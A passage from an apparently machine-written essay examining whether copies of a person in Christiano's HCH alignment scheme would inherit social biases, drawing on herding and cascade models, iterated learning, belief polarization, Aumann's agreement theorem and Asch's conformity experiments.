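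Another commenter suggested that 90% or even 99% of the work could go into designing incentives, monitoring the copies and training them to reason carefully. They said that most human projects could not spare that much effort, but that HCH could because it can copy people. Wentworth answered that HCH would have to do all that work itself, and that this seemed about as hard as aligning an AI in the first place.

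He was more hopeful about copies who could run experiments. He thought copies of himself would refuse to work as a bureaucracy and would instead form small teams, talk on forums and offer bounties for solutions. He also thought they would watch for catchy falsehoods, so he did not expect these to cripple them, though he was not confident. He was far more pessimistic about most other people. He guessed that most people believe a society of their own copies would work better than existing societies, and that most of them are wrong, which made him suspicious of his own optimism.

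Shah imagined that a coalition of his copies would do far better than he would alone, provided they had time to get used to a way of working together and improve it. He thought identical agents would have less politics even if they had ordinary human desires. Wentworth agreed that a small team of his own copies would do much better than he does alone. Both based their views of how copies would behave on what they could imagine. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about enormous trees of agents. Wentworth argued that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, while Shah thought a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents could use strategies that no human organization can. Shah accepted that selection among messages might become a major problem, but saw no good evidence that it would by itself make teams useless.

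### Safety problems in one person

Wei Dai was also sceptical about HCH, despite his questions to Wentworth. He had argued for years that AI designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe. His *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) notes that machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs designed to fool them and on inputs unlike their training data. He sees no reason to think human values are different. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of the human as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed its safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

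HCH is well outside that range. A person may have learned from experience that three people who agree are usually right, but none of that experience involved three copies of himself. His habit of trusting agreement could work well in everyday life and still mislead him in the HCH tree.

The designer of a rival proposal made a similar complaint to Wei Dai about Christiano's 2012 scheme, in which an emulated person decides what to value. The designer argued that emulating a whole person copies all their biases along with their moral reasoning, and compared later safeguards to corrections for "garbage input". The rival proposal would identify the standards people implicitly appeal to when they reflect, and follow only correct reasoning from those standards. Wei Dai was not convinced by its strong assumptions about the nature of morality. Someone has to decide what counts as correct reasoning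 before a machine can separate it from bias. Christiano's scheme leaves more of that decision to the emulated person, whose biases may affect it.

Wei Dai has also remarked that morality is in large part a status game, and that people ignore this because talking about status lowers their own. If he is right, good faith removes less bias than it seems to. Suppose a man gave up meat when all his friends did, and now sincerely believes that eating it is wrong. A copy of him would have no friends to impress but would still hold the belief. Carlsmith's ghost might gradually lose interest in status without ever finding out which of its values it had adopted to gain status. The man's reason for adopting his belief does not settle whether it is correct.

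On Arbital, Christiano raises a different doubt about his own proposal. Adults might be in the same position as the four-year-old in his example, who gets no better at thinking about political economy through the process. A smarter version of them might look back and conclude that the process was fine but they had not been smart enough to carry it out.

Christiano replies that there may be a threshold, which he calls universality, above which people know how to use the process well enough to overcome their limitations. Even with this help, the child would play chess terribly, while an adult would probably play perfectly. He concedes that without such a threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults will fail too, although their considered judgment might still be much wiser than they are. A person could also be above the threshold in chess and below it in dealing with other people.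 For example, an engineer who would never trust an untested beam may not think to check whether three colleagues who agree have all read the same report.

### Reasoning that evolved to persuade

Psychology offers some reasons to expect that social biases are part of how people think, and so would survive copying. In *Why Do Humans Reason?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge the arguments others gave them. On their account, a bias towards one's own side is useful for producing persuasive arguments, while listeners do better to be more demanding because they risk being misled.

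On this theory, a person thinking alone will tend to collect reasons for what they already believe, and more time may only give them more such reasons. People should reason much better in a group whose members disagree but want the right answer. Mercier and Sperber cite *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), in which the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil asked students which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with about 75% of groups.

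This result is encouraging for human discussion but less so for HCH. The students in a group could start with different answers, and someone who had chosen the wrong cards could hear an objection they had not thought of. Copies who receive the same question in the same circumstances start with the same answer. An asker can tell a copy to attack that answer, which makes use of the copy's talent for one-sided argument, but the asker has to think of doing so. The theory also leaves open whether a copy would read another copy's argument as critically as a stranger's. Experiments in which people judge their own disguised arguments bear on that question.

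Mercier and Sperber's account explains why a bias exists, and people can dispute the evolutionary history without disputing the bias. The argument that copies inherit the bias depends only on the claim that adults favour their own side when they produce arguments. An exact copy would do this whether the tendency came from natural selection or was learned through years of arguing with siblings.

### Copying the majority

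Some theories of cultural evolution make a similar claim about conformity. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson describe a tendency to adopt the commonest behavior more often than copying people at random would produce. Suppose a share p of farmers in a village plant early, and a newcomer looks at three of them. The chance that the newcomer plants early is

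p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where D measures the strength of the tendency. At D = 0 the newcomer copies one farmer at random, and at D = 1 always follows the majority of the three. If 60% of farmers plant early, these rules give 60% and 64.8%. The extra 4.8 percentage points come from favouring the majority.

This can be a good rule. If each farmer has tried both planting times and probably found the better one, a majority of three is more reliable than any one of them, for the same reason that voting reduced errors among independent copies. Joseph Henrich and Boyd (1998) used simulations in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission* to show that natural selection would favour such a tendency under a wide range of conditions. The theory therefore doesn't imply that following a majority is always a bias. But the rule can mislead the newcomer if all three farmers copied the same almanac,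 and agreement among copies of one person is closer to that case.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes disagrees about where such habits come from. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that distinctively human ways of learning from others are largely products of culture. On her account, children learn rules about whom to copy from the people around them, using general abilities to learn and remember that are not specially adapted for the purpose. Someone raised among people who questioned majorities might therefore have quite different habits from someone raised among people who trusted them.

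Heyes's argument weakens the claim that every human would bring the same conformity into HCH, but a copy of an adult would still have whatever conformity that adult had learned. If she is right, the choice of person matters more, and training that person before making the copies could help, as Shah hoped. Members of a standing assembly might also unlearn the habit over many years, but copies in plain HCH don't have that much time.

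### Whether a copy can see its own fault

A person who knew about their own biases could ask copies to look out for them. But Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) found in *The Bias Blind Spot* that people tend to think they have fewer biases than others do. In three surveys, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read how a bias could have affected their ratings, and still insisted that the ratings were accurate. Other participants, who explained their results on a test, considered a peer's self-serving explanation biased but not their own similar one.

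Choosing a cleverer person to copy does not seem to help. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested people on classic errors of judgment and asked how prone they thought they and others were to these errors. People with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot, which is the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors, so recognizing that one is as biased as everybody else is not enough to correct a biased answer.

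Pronin, Jonah Berger and Sarah Molouki found the same asymmetry for conformity in *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep* (2007). People thought others conformed more than they themselves did. The researchers traced this to people judging themselves by their own thoughts and motives but others by what they do. For example, someone who buys the same coat as all her friends remembers thinking about the lining and the price, but doesn't remember wanting to fit in.

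That explanation partly defends HCH. A copy who receives another copy's answer can't see the thoughts that produced it, so he might notice a bias that its writer missed, just as he would notice a stranger's. This works best if the answer is brief. If the writer includes all his reasoning, the reader may find it sensible because he would reason the same way. Nobody has tested people on exact copies of themselves, so we don't know whether a reader would treat a copy as himself or as somebody else.

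### A person who yields only when watched

A copy could keep a bias it cannot see without the bias affecting its answers. Suppose Ruth marks history essays with two colleagues. When they announce their marks aloud and the other two agree against her, she changes her mark to match theirs in 8 cases out of 20. When all three write their marks on unsigned slips and see the others' marks before handing in a final one, she never changes hers. Ruth is disposed to yield when other people see her disagree.

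Suppose HCH uses copies of Ruth. A copy who receives one essay and the question "What mark does this deserve?" has no one to disagree with, so her tendency to yield has no effect. Another copy receives the same essay with the words "I would give this 14. What would you give?" She thinks it deserves 11, and she knows that the asker will read her answer. Whether she says 11 depends on why the real Ruth yields. If Ruth yields because her colleagues can make the next staff meeting unpleasant, the copy has nothing to fear and will probably say 11. If Ruth is embarrassed to contradict anyone who will read her answer, the copy may say 14.

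An experiment on the real Ruth could help distinguish these explanations. She could look at the marks given by a stranger she will never meet, then send the stranger her own signed marks. If she still yielded, fear of her colleagues could not be the whole explanation, and a tree in which askers reveal their opinions would be risky. If she stopped yielding, we would have some reason to expect her copies to stop too, though writing to a stranger differs from writing to oneself.

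The design of the tree then determines how much damage the disposition does. Suppose that any reader is enough to make Ruth yield, that askers reveal their own marks in one question out of ten, that a copy would otherwise disagree with a quarter of those marks, and that she yields in 40% of such cases. The share of answers affected is

0.1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.01, or 1%.

If the designers let every copy see an earlier mark and told her that others would read her answer, the share would rise to 10%, even though Ruth's disposition would be the same in both trees. Claims about inherited bias therefore need to specify what triggers the bias and how often copies would encounter that trigger.

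The right precaution depends on the person. The woman who trusts her friends about the pharmacy's closing time would make the same mistake even if she answered in secret, but hiding her friends' answers from her would prevent it.

Keeping copies apart also cannot remove the effects that a social bias had on the person's beliefs before the copying. Suppose Ruth has attended marking meetings for twenty years and has gradually come to believe in the standards she first accepted to avoid an argument. A copy of her who works alone, with no audience and plenty of time, will sincerely give the marks she learned to give in the meetings. To find out whether those marks are too generous, she would need to compare them with the judgment of someone who had never attended the meetings, and the meetings have influenced every copy of Ruth.

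## The view that exchange produces the biases even among perfect reasoners

Even if Ruth and her colleagues were unafraid of one another and judged every essay as well as anyone could, their meetings might still settle on the wrong mark. Each would have noticed something the others had missed, and would learn what the others had noticed only through the marks they announced. On a third view of HCH, some herding and polarization comes from who sees what, and in what order, so better motives and better reasoning wouldn't remove all of it. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have built mathematical models in which people follow the rules of probability and still go wrong as a group. How far these models apply to HCH depends on whether copies of one person meet their assumptions.

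### Sensible people in a herd

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) describes a hundred people choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, all the hints are equally reliable, and people arrive one at a time and see where earlier arrivals went. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's hint cancels the first person's, leaving only the 51% chance that favours A, so he goes there too. He would have gone there whatever his hint, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position he was in. All hundred people eat at A, although their hints taken together made it practically certain that B was better.

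In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) define an informational cascade as the point at which a person does best to follow those ahead of them regardless of their own information. Suppose valuers announce in turn whether a painting is genuine or fake, and both are equally likely beforehand. Each valuer has run a private test that is right two times in three, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, each goes by their own test.

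The first valuer announces what her test showed. The second does the same, because a contrary result only brings him to a tie. If both say "genuine" and the third valuer's test says "fake", she has two results on one side and one on the other. A test is twice as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds that the painting is genuine are

2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1,

and she says "genuine". She would have said so with either test result, so the fourth valuer learns nothing from her and follows the first two as well, as does everyone after him.

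The first two tests are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and disagree with probability 4/9. If they disagree they cancel out, and the third valuer starts afresh. The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

By the tenth valuer, a cascade has begun in about 98% of cases. If 101 valuers had just handed in their test results, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. The outcome also depends on how undecided people choose. Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin, which makes two in seven cascades wrong, because the second person's verdict can match the first even when their own test pointed the other way. Banerjee's formal model has undecided people follow their own signal. He chose this assumption to minimize herding, but they still herd.

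None of these valuers conforms in the sense of giving other people's views more weight than they deserve. The third valuer is right to think that the first two verdicts outweigh her own view, and following them makes her correct 80% of the time instead of 67%. If the hundredth valuer reasons properly, she knows that most of the verdicts she has heard carried no information, so she is no more confident than the fourth.

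A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. Suppose the owner publishes one more test of the same quality, and the result is "fake". The odds that the painting is genuine fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next valuer whose own test result is "fake" is then back at a tie and says "fake". Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why customs that everyone seemed to accept can collapse within a few years.

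### Ten boxes of letters

Copies of Hugh who have identical information have no private signals to lose, but copies with different information do. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether an old treaty is a forgery, and gives each of ten copies a different box of letters to read. If they all report to him separately, as in plain HCH, he receives ten pieces of evidence. If he consults them in turn and tells each one what the earlier copies concluded, the third may just repeat the first two's conclusion, and Hugh won't receive the evidence from the third box.

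Copies can avoid this by sending their evidence along with their conclusions. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if people could see earlier signals as well as actions, a long enough run of contrary signals would change everyone's behavior. Christiano's formal version on Arbital allows each answer to be a file of up to a gigabyte, so a copy has plenty of room to describe the letters, though the reader may not have time to study them.

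Good faith also helps more than the third view suggests. In Banerjee's model each person is rewarded only for their own choice, and he calls the harm that choice does to later people an externality. If the second diner had followed his own hint and gone to B, the third would have followed hers, and so would everyone after her. He had no selfish reason to do this, but he might have done it if he had cared about the other ninety-eight. Similarly, a copy who wants the final answer to be right should report what his box suggests, even when he thinks the earlier copies are probably correct.

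The copy also has to realize that his report is more useful to Hugh if it leaves out what others found, and the wording of the question may mislead him. If he is asked "Is the treaty a forgery?", he will naturally give his best overall judgment, which includes what he has heard from others. Asking "What do these letters suggest, leaving aside what anyone else found?" gets Hugh the information he needs.

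Banerjee points out that before people know their places in the queue, they might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. If the first eleven valuers gave their verdicts without hearing one another's, later valuers would fall into a wrong cascade about 9% of the time instead of 20%. Each of the first eleven would be less accurate, which a valuer might resent. But Hugh loses nothing if a copy at the bottom of the tree gives a worse answer and the final answer is better as a result.

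### A message passed down a line

Cascades require several people with evidence of their own. Another model, iterated learning, starts with a single piece of evidence and follows it along a chain. Researchers on the evolution of language use the term for a process in which each person learns from someone who learned the same way. The first learner hears some speech, forms a belief about the language behind it, and speaks accordingly. The next learner hears only what the first one says, and the process repeats down the chain.

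Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, asked what the learners in such a chain end up believing if they reason perfectly. All the learners start with the same prior, the probability they give each hypothesis before they hear anything, and revise it correctly when a message arrives. Each then adopts a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its revised probability, so a learner who is 70% sure of a hypothesis adopts it 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain grows longer, the chance that a learner adopts a given hypothesis approaches its prior probability. This holds whatever the first learner heard, as long as the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other.

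The core of the proof is short. Write P(h) for the prior probability of a hypothesis h, and P(d|h) for the chance that someone who believes h sends the message d. If one learner's beliefs are already distributed as the prior, the message d occurs with probability P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h), summed over all hypotheses. The next learner adopts h with probability P(h|d), so overall the chance of h is

Σ P(h|d)P(d) = P(h), summed over all messages.

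A chain that starts at the prior therefore stays there from one learner to the next, and by a standard theorem about random processes, chains that start anywhere else move towards it.

Suppose copies of Hugh pass along an answer about why a ship sank. Before seeing any evidence, Hugh gives a storm 80% and a fire 20%. The first copy reads the ship's log and becomes convinced that it was a fire. Each copy's message matches what he believes 90% of the time. A copy who reads "storm" gives the storm a probability of 0.72/0.74, or 97%, and one who reads "fire" gives it 0.08/0.26, or 31%. If the previous copy believed in the fire, the chance that the next one adopts the storm is

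0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.31 ≈ 0.37.

If the previous copy believed in the storm, the same calculation gives about 0.91. The chance that a successor of the copy who read the log believes in the storm is 37% after one step, 57% after two, 68% after three, 77% after five and 80% after ten. It would also settle at 80% if the log had convinced the first copy that there was a storm, so after ten steps the log makes almost no difference.

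The model assumes that everyone has the same prior. This is a simplification for the speakers of a language but literally true of copies, so in this respect the model fits HCH better. Griffiths and Kalish also take the prior to include everything that makes an idea easier or harder for a learner to accept, whether innate or learned. A long chain of Hughs would then return whatever Hugh was already inclined to think. The theorem therefore gives some support to the view that copies inherit biases, since the leaning is Hugh's own and the exchange removes the evidence that might have corrected it.

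The copies in this example are also not quite perfect reasoners. Trusting a message 90% of the time is correct for a language learner, who wants to know how the previous speaker talks. But the tenth copy wants to know what happened to the ship, and the copy who wrote to him may be wrong about that. If he allowed for how many copies the message had passed through, he would stay close to 80% whichever message he received. He wouldn't be overconfident, but he still couldn't recover what was in the log.

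### When copies choose the likeliest belief

The result changes if each copy picks the more probable hypothesis instead of choosing at random. With messages that are right 90% of the time, a copy who reads "fire" gives the storm only 31%, so he picks the fire. Every copy adopts whatever he reads, and because one message in ten is wrong, the chain drifts to 50% for each cause, with no influence from Hugh's prior. But if messages are right less than 80% of the time, no single message can outweigh the prior. At 75%, a copy who reads "fire" still gives the storm 57%, so he and everyone after him pick the storm.

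Vague messages can make the chain more extreme than the prior. Suppose half the messages would be equally likely whichever cause the sender believed in, such as "the crew had no time to launch the boats", and the rest are right 90% of the time. A copy who gets a vague message falls back on his prior and picks the storm. From a believer in the fire, the next copy moves to the storm with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. From a believer in the storm, he moves to the fire with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. In the long run the share who believe in the storm is

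0.55 / (0.55 + 0.05) ≈ 92%.

Hugh thought a storm was 80% likely, and 92% of his copies ended up believing there would be one, without anyone finding a new reason to. The outcome resembles a group shift, even though each copy only chose what seemed most likely to him.

Sending the original question with each message would keep the question from becoming garbled but would not otherwise slow the drift. Attaching the log would slow it. Suppose the log's contents are nine times as likely if there was a fire as if there was a storm. Hugh's odds for the storm then fall from 4:1 to 4:9, or a probability of 31%. If every copy reads both the log and the previous message and treats them as separate evidence, 31% replaces the prior in the theorem, and a chain of copies who choose at random settles there. A single copy with the log would have reached the same probability, so the rest of the chain no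 longer does any harm, though it adds nothing.

For a chain of learners to improve on its first member, later members need new evidence and a good way to pass on what they know. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) discusses earlier work by Beppu and Griffiths in which each learner received new data from the world as well as information from the previous learner. Learners who received only examples from the previous person ended up no better than someone working alone, while those who received that person's full beliefs, including how plausible each possibility was, eventually found the truth. *Cultural ratcheting results primarily from semantic compression* argues that Beppu and Griffiths's mathematical model contains an error and offers its own explanation of their experimental results.

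Whalen and colleagues recruited 927 people online and arranged them in chains. Each person had to say which of eight blocks were "blickets", and saw two, four or six of the blocks placed on a machine that lit up 90% of the time for a blicket and 10% of the time for anything else. They also saw how the previous person had sorted all eight. Accuracy generally rose over the early generations and then mostly levelled off, with more errors remaining when the rule was hard and people had seen few blocks. The previous person's full list of answers was useful, but it didn't show which answers that person had tested and which they had guessed.

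In a tree, a copy who sends up only the word "fire" is in the position of those participants. If he instead writes "about 70% fire, because the log mentions smoke at noon, but I haven't checked the weather records", the reader can combine his evidence with that of other copies. An asker in HCH can also send a second copy to read the log, which nobody in a chain can do.

### Moving apart on the same evidence

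Drift along a chain brings people back to a shared starting point. In belief polarization, by contrast, two people who disagree see the same evidence and each becomes more convinced of their own view. Jern, Chang and Kemp argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that correct reasoning can sometimes produce this result. In simulations for an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), they found that it was relatively common within the class of models they considered.

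For example, two neighbours read a water company's announcement that the tap water is safe. Anna already thought there was a 70% chance that it was safe, and she trusts the company. She thinks it would make such an announcement 90% of the time if the water were safe and 30% of the time if it weren't. Ben thought the chance was 30%, and he believes the company makes such announcements mainly when it has something to hide. He puts the figures at 20% if the water is safe and 60% if it isn't. After the announcement, Anna's confidence that the water is safe rises to 0.63/0.72, or 87.5%, while Ben's falls to 0.06/0.48, or 12.5%. Both applied the rules of probability correctly to their beliefs about the company.

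Two fresh copies of Hugh would not divide like this, because they hold the same beliefs about the company. They could divide only if one of them had read something since the copying that made him distrust the company.

Limited memory can also divide reasonable people. In *Rational Social and Political Polarization* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Singer and colleagues simulated groups whose members share reasons but can remember only a few. The groups tended to split when members who ran out of room forgot the reasons that fitted worst with their overall view. Singer and colleagues argue that such forgetting is a rational way to manage a limited memory. Suppose there are three reasons for a new road, with strengths 5, 4 and 2, and three against it, with strengths 4, 3 and 3, and each person can remember only four. Someone who leans towards the road drops the two weakest reasons against it,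 leaving 11 points for and 4 against. Someone who leans against it drops the two weakest reasons for it, leaving 5 for and 10 against.

One objection is that either person could follow a better policy and drop the weakest reasons, whichever side those reasons support. HCH can also store reasons outside any one copy's memory, so nobody has to forget them for good. Still, a copy with one day to condense ten long reports has to leave out most of what he reads. If he keeps the reasons that fit his view, the arguments available to the tree become even more one-sided.

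### Predicting one's own change of mind

People can often predict which way a discussion will push them, which is harder to reconcile with perfect reasoning. Under the usual rules of probability, a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. If Anna expects tomorrow's reading to make her more suspicious of the water on average, she should be more suspicious today.

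*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a forum post about the philosopher's work, describes an undecided man who gives 50% to each of two unrelated political claims. He therefore gives 50% to the claims being either both true or both false. He knows that he will soon become either a Republican who believes both claims or a Democrat who rejects both. Either way, he will be more confident than he is now that the claims are both true or both false. He can therefore foresee how his confidence will change, which the usual rules forbid.

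Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, accepts that people polarize predictably but denies that this makes them irrational. He objects that the usual rules leave out ambiguous evidence, where it is reasonable to be unsure what one ought to think. He argues that looking for something in particular often produces evidence that is ambiguous in only one direction. Suppose Hugh searches for a flaw in an argument against his own view. If he finds one, he knows it is there, but if he finds none, he may have missed one and may not know how likely that was.

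If Hugh thinks there is a 50% chance that an argument has a flaw, and he finds half of the flaws that exist, he has a 25% chance of finding one. If he fails, his estimate should drop to one third under the usual rules. His average estimate afterward is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 50%, which is where he began. But if his uncertainty about his own ability to spot flaws makes it reasonable to drop only to 40%, the average becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 55%. By looking for flaws in one argument after another on the other side, he can expect to become steadily more sure that those arguments are bad. Dorst reports an experiment in which this kind of search had polarizing effects, and simulations in which it produced confirmation bias and group polarization.

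According to Dorst, models like the one with Anna and Ben cannot explain this, because they keep the rule that people cannot predict their own polarization. *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* traces the problem to an assumption in those models about the form that evidence takes, and says that one can reject it while still expressing beliefs as probabilities. A defender of the usual rules can reply that if Hugh can foresee a five-point rise, he can subtract it. Dorst's case depends on Hugh not knowing how good he is at finding flaws.

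A person in HCH could test how often he misses flaws by having one set of his copies plant flaws in a thousand arguments and another set look for them. If they found half, he would know that a search that finds no flaw should lower his probability of one from one half to one third. But if he didn't think to run this test, Dorst's account would apply especially well to his copies, because they would all lean the same way, search the same side's arguments for flaws, and grow more confident together.

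### Agreement that everyone expected

Agreement alone should not make perfect reasoners more extreme. Members of an echo chamber trust insiders and distrust outsiders, and critics worry that members who agree will keep raising each other's confidence without limit. Levy (2021), in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, replies that evidence should move people only to the extent that they did not expect it. Members who already expect one another's support should give it little weight, so each further round of agreement adds less.

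Copies are an extreme case. Suppose Hugh is 70% sure of an answer and asks a stranger who is right 70% of the time on such questions, independently of him. If the stranger agrees, Hugh should become 84% sure. If he instead asks a copy of himself who would agree 95% of the time when he is right and 90% of the time when he is wrong, agreement should raise his confidence only to 71%.

Levy responds to the objection that this describes ideal reasoners instead of real people by arguing that the evidence that people depart from ideal reasoning in this way is weaker than critics suppose. Experiments on discussion groups can test that claim. Even on his argument, HCH is only partly protected, because he accepts that misleading evidence will mislead a rational person and that the order in which people receive evidence can stop them reaching the truth. He therefore recommends improving the evidence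 that enters an echo chamber rather than trying to make its members more rational. For HCH, that would mean giving copies of Hugh different sources to read before they discuss anything.

### Why copies should agree, and what they may agree on

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfect reasoners with the same prior must assign the same probability to a claim if each knows the other's current probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. This holds even if they started with different private information. Real people can avoid this result by having different priors, but two new copies of Hugh can't, because they start with the same one.

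Suppose two copies start at 50% on whether a bridge is safe. One reads a report that makes him 80% confident that it is, and the other reads an independent report that makes him 30% confident. When they exchange these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The odds combine to 4/1 × 3/7 = 12/7, so both arrive at 63%. Either could refuse to move only if he thought the other's report was worthless or the other's reasoning was faulty, and it is hard to think that of someone who starts from the same beliefs and thinks the same way.

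This makes a lasting split into camps unlikely in a standing assembly, at least at first. After many years, the members might weigh evidence so differently that they no longer shared a prior in any useful sense. Hugh is not a perfect reasoner either, and copies who had publicly defended a position might cling to it as stubbornly as strangers would.

Aumann's theorem doesn't determine what probability the copies will agree on. If each had read a separate report that made it 70% confident in the bridge, the combined odds would be 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or 84%. Both copies would be more confident than before, which has the form of a group shift but is correct if the reports were independent. If both reports relied on one engineer's measurements, the copies should have stayed near 70%. An observer who saw only their probabilities before and after the exchange could not tell good reasoning from a bias.

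Agreement also doesn't mean that the copies have shared everything they know. Suppose somebody tosses two fair coins, shows one to each copy, and asks whether the coins match. Each copy puts the probability at 50%. They agree immediately and learn nothing from each other, although they could have answered the question by describing their coins.

### Answers that sustain themselves

Perfect agreement can also preserve an error that no evidence ever supported. Christiano's definition of considered judgment, J = R^J, requires only that the person's answer after consulting J match the answer J gave. Suppose two chess positions lead back to each other, so that the game could go on forever. If J's answer is that White wins from both, a person who checks either position finds that it leads to a win for White and confirms the answer. The person would likewise confirm an answer that Black wins from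 both. Christiano notes on Arbital that such a loop could receive any value, although the right answer is a draw.

In the comments on Christiano's post about HCH, cousin_it asked what other strange solutions there might be besides a self-copying answer like Christiano's virus. One possibility was that HCH might become irrationally convinced that, for example, God exists but nobody can communicate the proof. This kind of answer is harder to detect because it explains why a copy who looks for the proof can't find it. Each copy trusts the report he receives and passes it on, though nobody at any level has seen a proof.

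Ordinary deference to a majority is enough to create a wrong solution. Suppose a person asks J the same question three times and adopts the majority answer, except that 2% of the time he slips and gives the other one. Let x be the chance that J gives the wrong answer, independently each time. A majority of three is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³, so J = R^J requires

x = 0.02 + 0.96(3x² − 2x³).

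This has three solutions, at about 2%, 50% and 98%. The middle one is unstable, since a slight change in either direction would grow if the process were repeated. The other two are equally stable. The person follows the same sensible rule in both, but is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other.

Independent work can remove the bad solution. If the person ignores J in 30% of cases and works out the answer himself, with a 10% chance of error, the equation has only one solution, in which he is wrong about 5% of the time. He does slightly worse than in the good solution, where other people's answers were nearly always right.

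Christiano told cousin_it that if a bad solution exists, designers have to rule it out rather than expect the method to find the right one by itself. His own proposal for building J shows why. A prediction program would answer 99% of questions by predicting what the person would have said. For the remaining 1%, the person would work through the question with the program's help and add the answer to the record the program learns from. A perfect program would satisfy J = R^J, but so would one that had learned a self-sustaining wrong answer from that record.

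If close scrutiny fails to catch such answers, Christiano would fall back on allowing only well-founded questions, where every chain of questions ends. Richard Kennaway's rule about smaller questions would guarantee this. The copies at the bottom then answer without help, and each level's answers determine those of the level above, so the whole tree has exactly one solution.

That solution may not be a good one. Suppose each copy in a ten-level tree asks three copies below him the same question and follows the majority, with the same 2% chance of a slip. If the copies at the bottom are independently wrong 20% of the time, the person at the top is wrong about 2% of the time. If they are wrong 60% of the time, he is wrong about 98% of the time. Well-founded questions prevent an answer from supporting itself in a circle, but the result still depends on how accurate the copies are when they have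 nobody to consult.

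## Conformity and deference when conditions improve

A wrong majority can spread through a tree only if copies who could have found the right answer give it up. Psychologists have measured how readily people do this since the 1950s, mostly with one simple task. In variations of this task, they have hidden people's answers from the group, given them a shared goal, paid them for accuracy and let them look for longer. Each change is a small step towards one of the idealizing conditions, so it gives a rough idea of how much conformity that condition would remove.

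### Matching lines

Solomon Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, sat a male college student in a classroom with several others and showed them two cards, one with a single line and the other with three. Each person in turn said aloud which of the three lines matched the single line, and the student answered next to last. Everyone else was working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all chose the same wrong line, which differed from the right one by at least three quarters of an inch. The task was easy, since 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a wrong majority gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never yielded, and another quarter yielded at least eight times out of twelve.

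In interviews right after the experiment, many students who had yielded said they saw the lines correctly but did not want to look odd. "It takes a lot of nerve to go in opposition to them," said one who had gone along ten times. Others had decided something was wrong with their eyes and the group must be right. A very few insisted that they had reported what they saw. The most independent students often doubted themselves too. Some even thought the majority was probably right, but gave their own answers because the experimenter had asked for them.

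Students who had yielded also underestimated how often they had done so, by four rounds on average. Some who had yielded ten or twelve times recalled only one or two. Asch thought most of them were unwilling to admit how often they had yielded, and a copy might have less reason to feel ashamed. But if some of the students believed their own estimates, asking a copy how much an earlier answer influenced him would be a poor way to find out.

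The interviews reveal two reasons for yielding. Deutsch and Gerard set out to separate them in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). People go along with what others expect of them in approval-driven conformity, which Deutsch and Gerard called normative, and take others' answers as evidence about the world in information-driven conformity.

Yielding to the group because its answers are evidence could be reasonable in the line task. Suppose two lines are possible matches, and each person independently picks the right one 99% of the time. If three people choose one line and a fourth chooses the other, the odds that the three are right are 99² to 1, or 9,801 to 1. A student who took the others' answers as honest and independent therefore had good reason to yield, and was wrong only because Asch had arranged those answers. This reasoning does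 not justify a student who could see that the group was wrong and agreed anyway.

### Answers the group never hears

In one variation, Asch had 14 students arrive late and write their answers down while the others announced theirs. The error rate fell to 12.5%, about a third of what it had been, and nobody followed the majority when it chose the worse of the two wrong lines. But 13 of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's, so they still expected one person to see what they wrote. A copy in HCH is in much the same position, because the asker reads whatever he writes.

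Deutsch and Gerard tried to make participants' answers anonymous. Participants sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and watched lights that supposedly showed the choices of three other people. In 24 rounds, the lights all showed the same wrong line. Participants made an average of 5.92 errors in these rounds, compared with 7.08 for people who sat with three accomplices and answered aloud. Anonymity therefore reduced errors by only about a sixth, although some participants had not realized that they were anonymous.

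Removing the audience thus reduced yielding by two thirds in one experiment and by a sixth in the other. Both figures are rough, because each of these groups had only 13 or 14 people. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong under anonymity, probably mostly because participants treated the others' answers as information. By the calculation above, people who fully trusted the lights would have followed them almost every time, so most of these participants still trusted their own eyes more.

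### A shared goal

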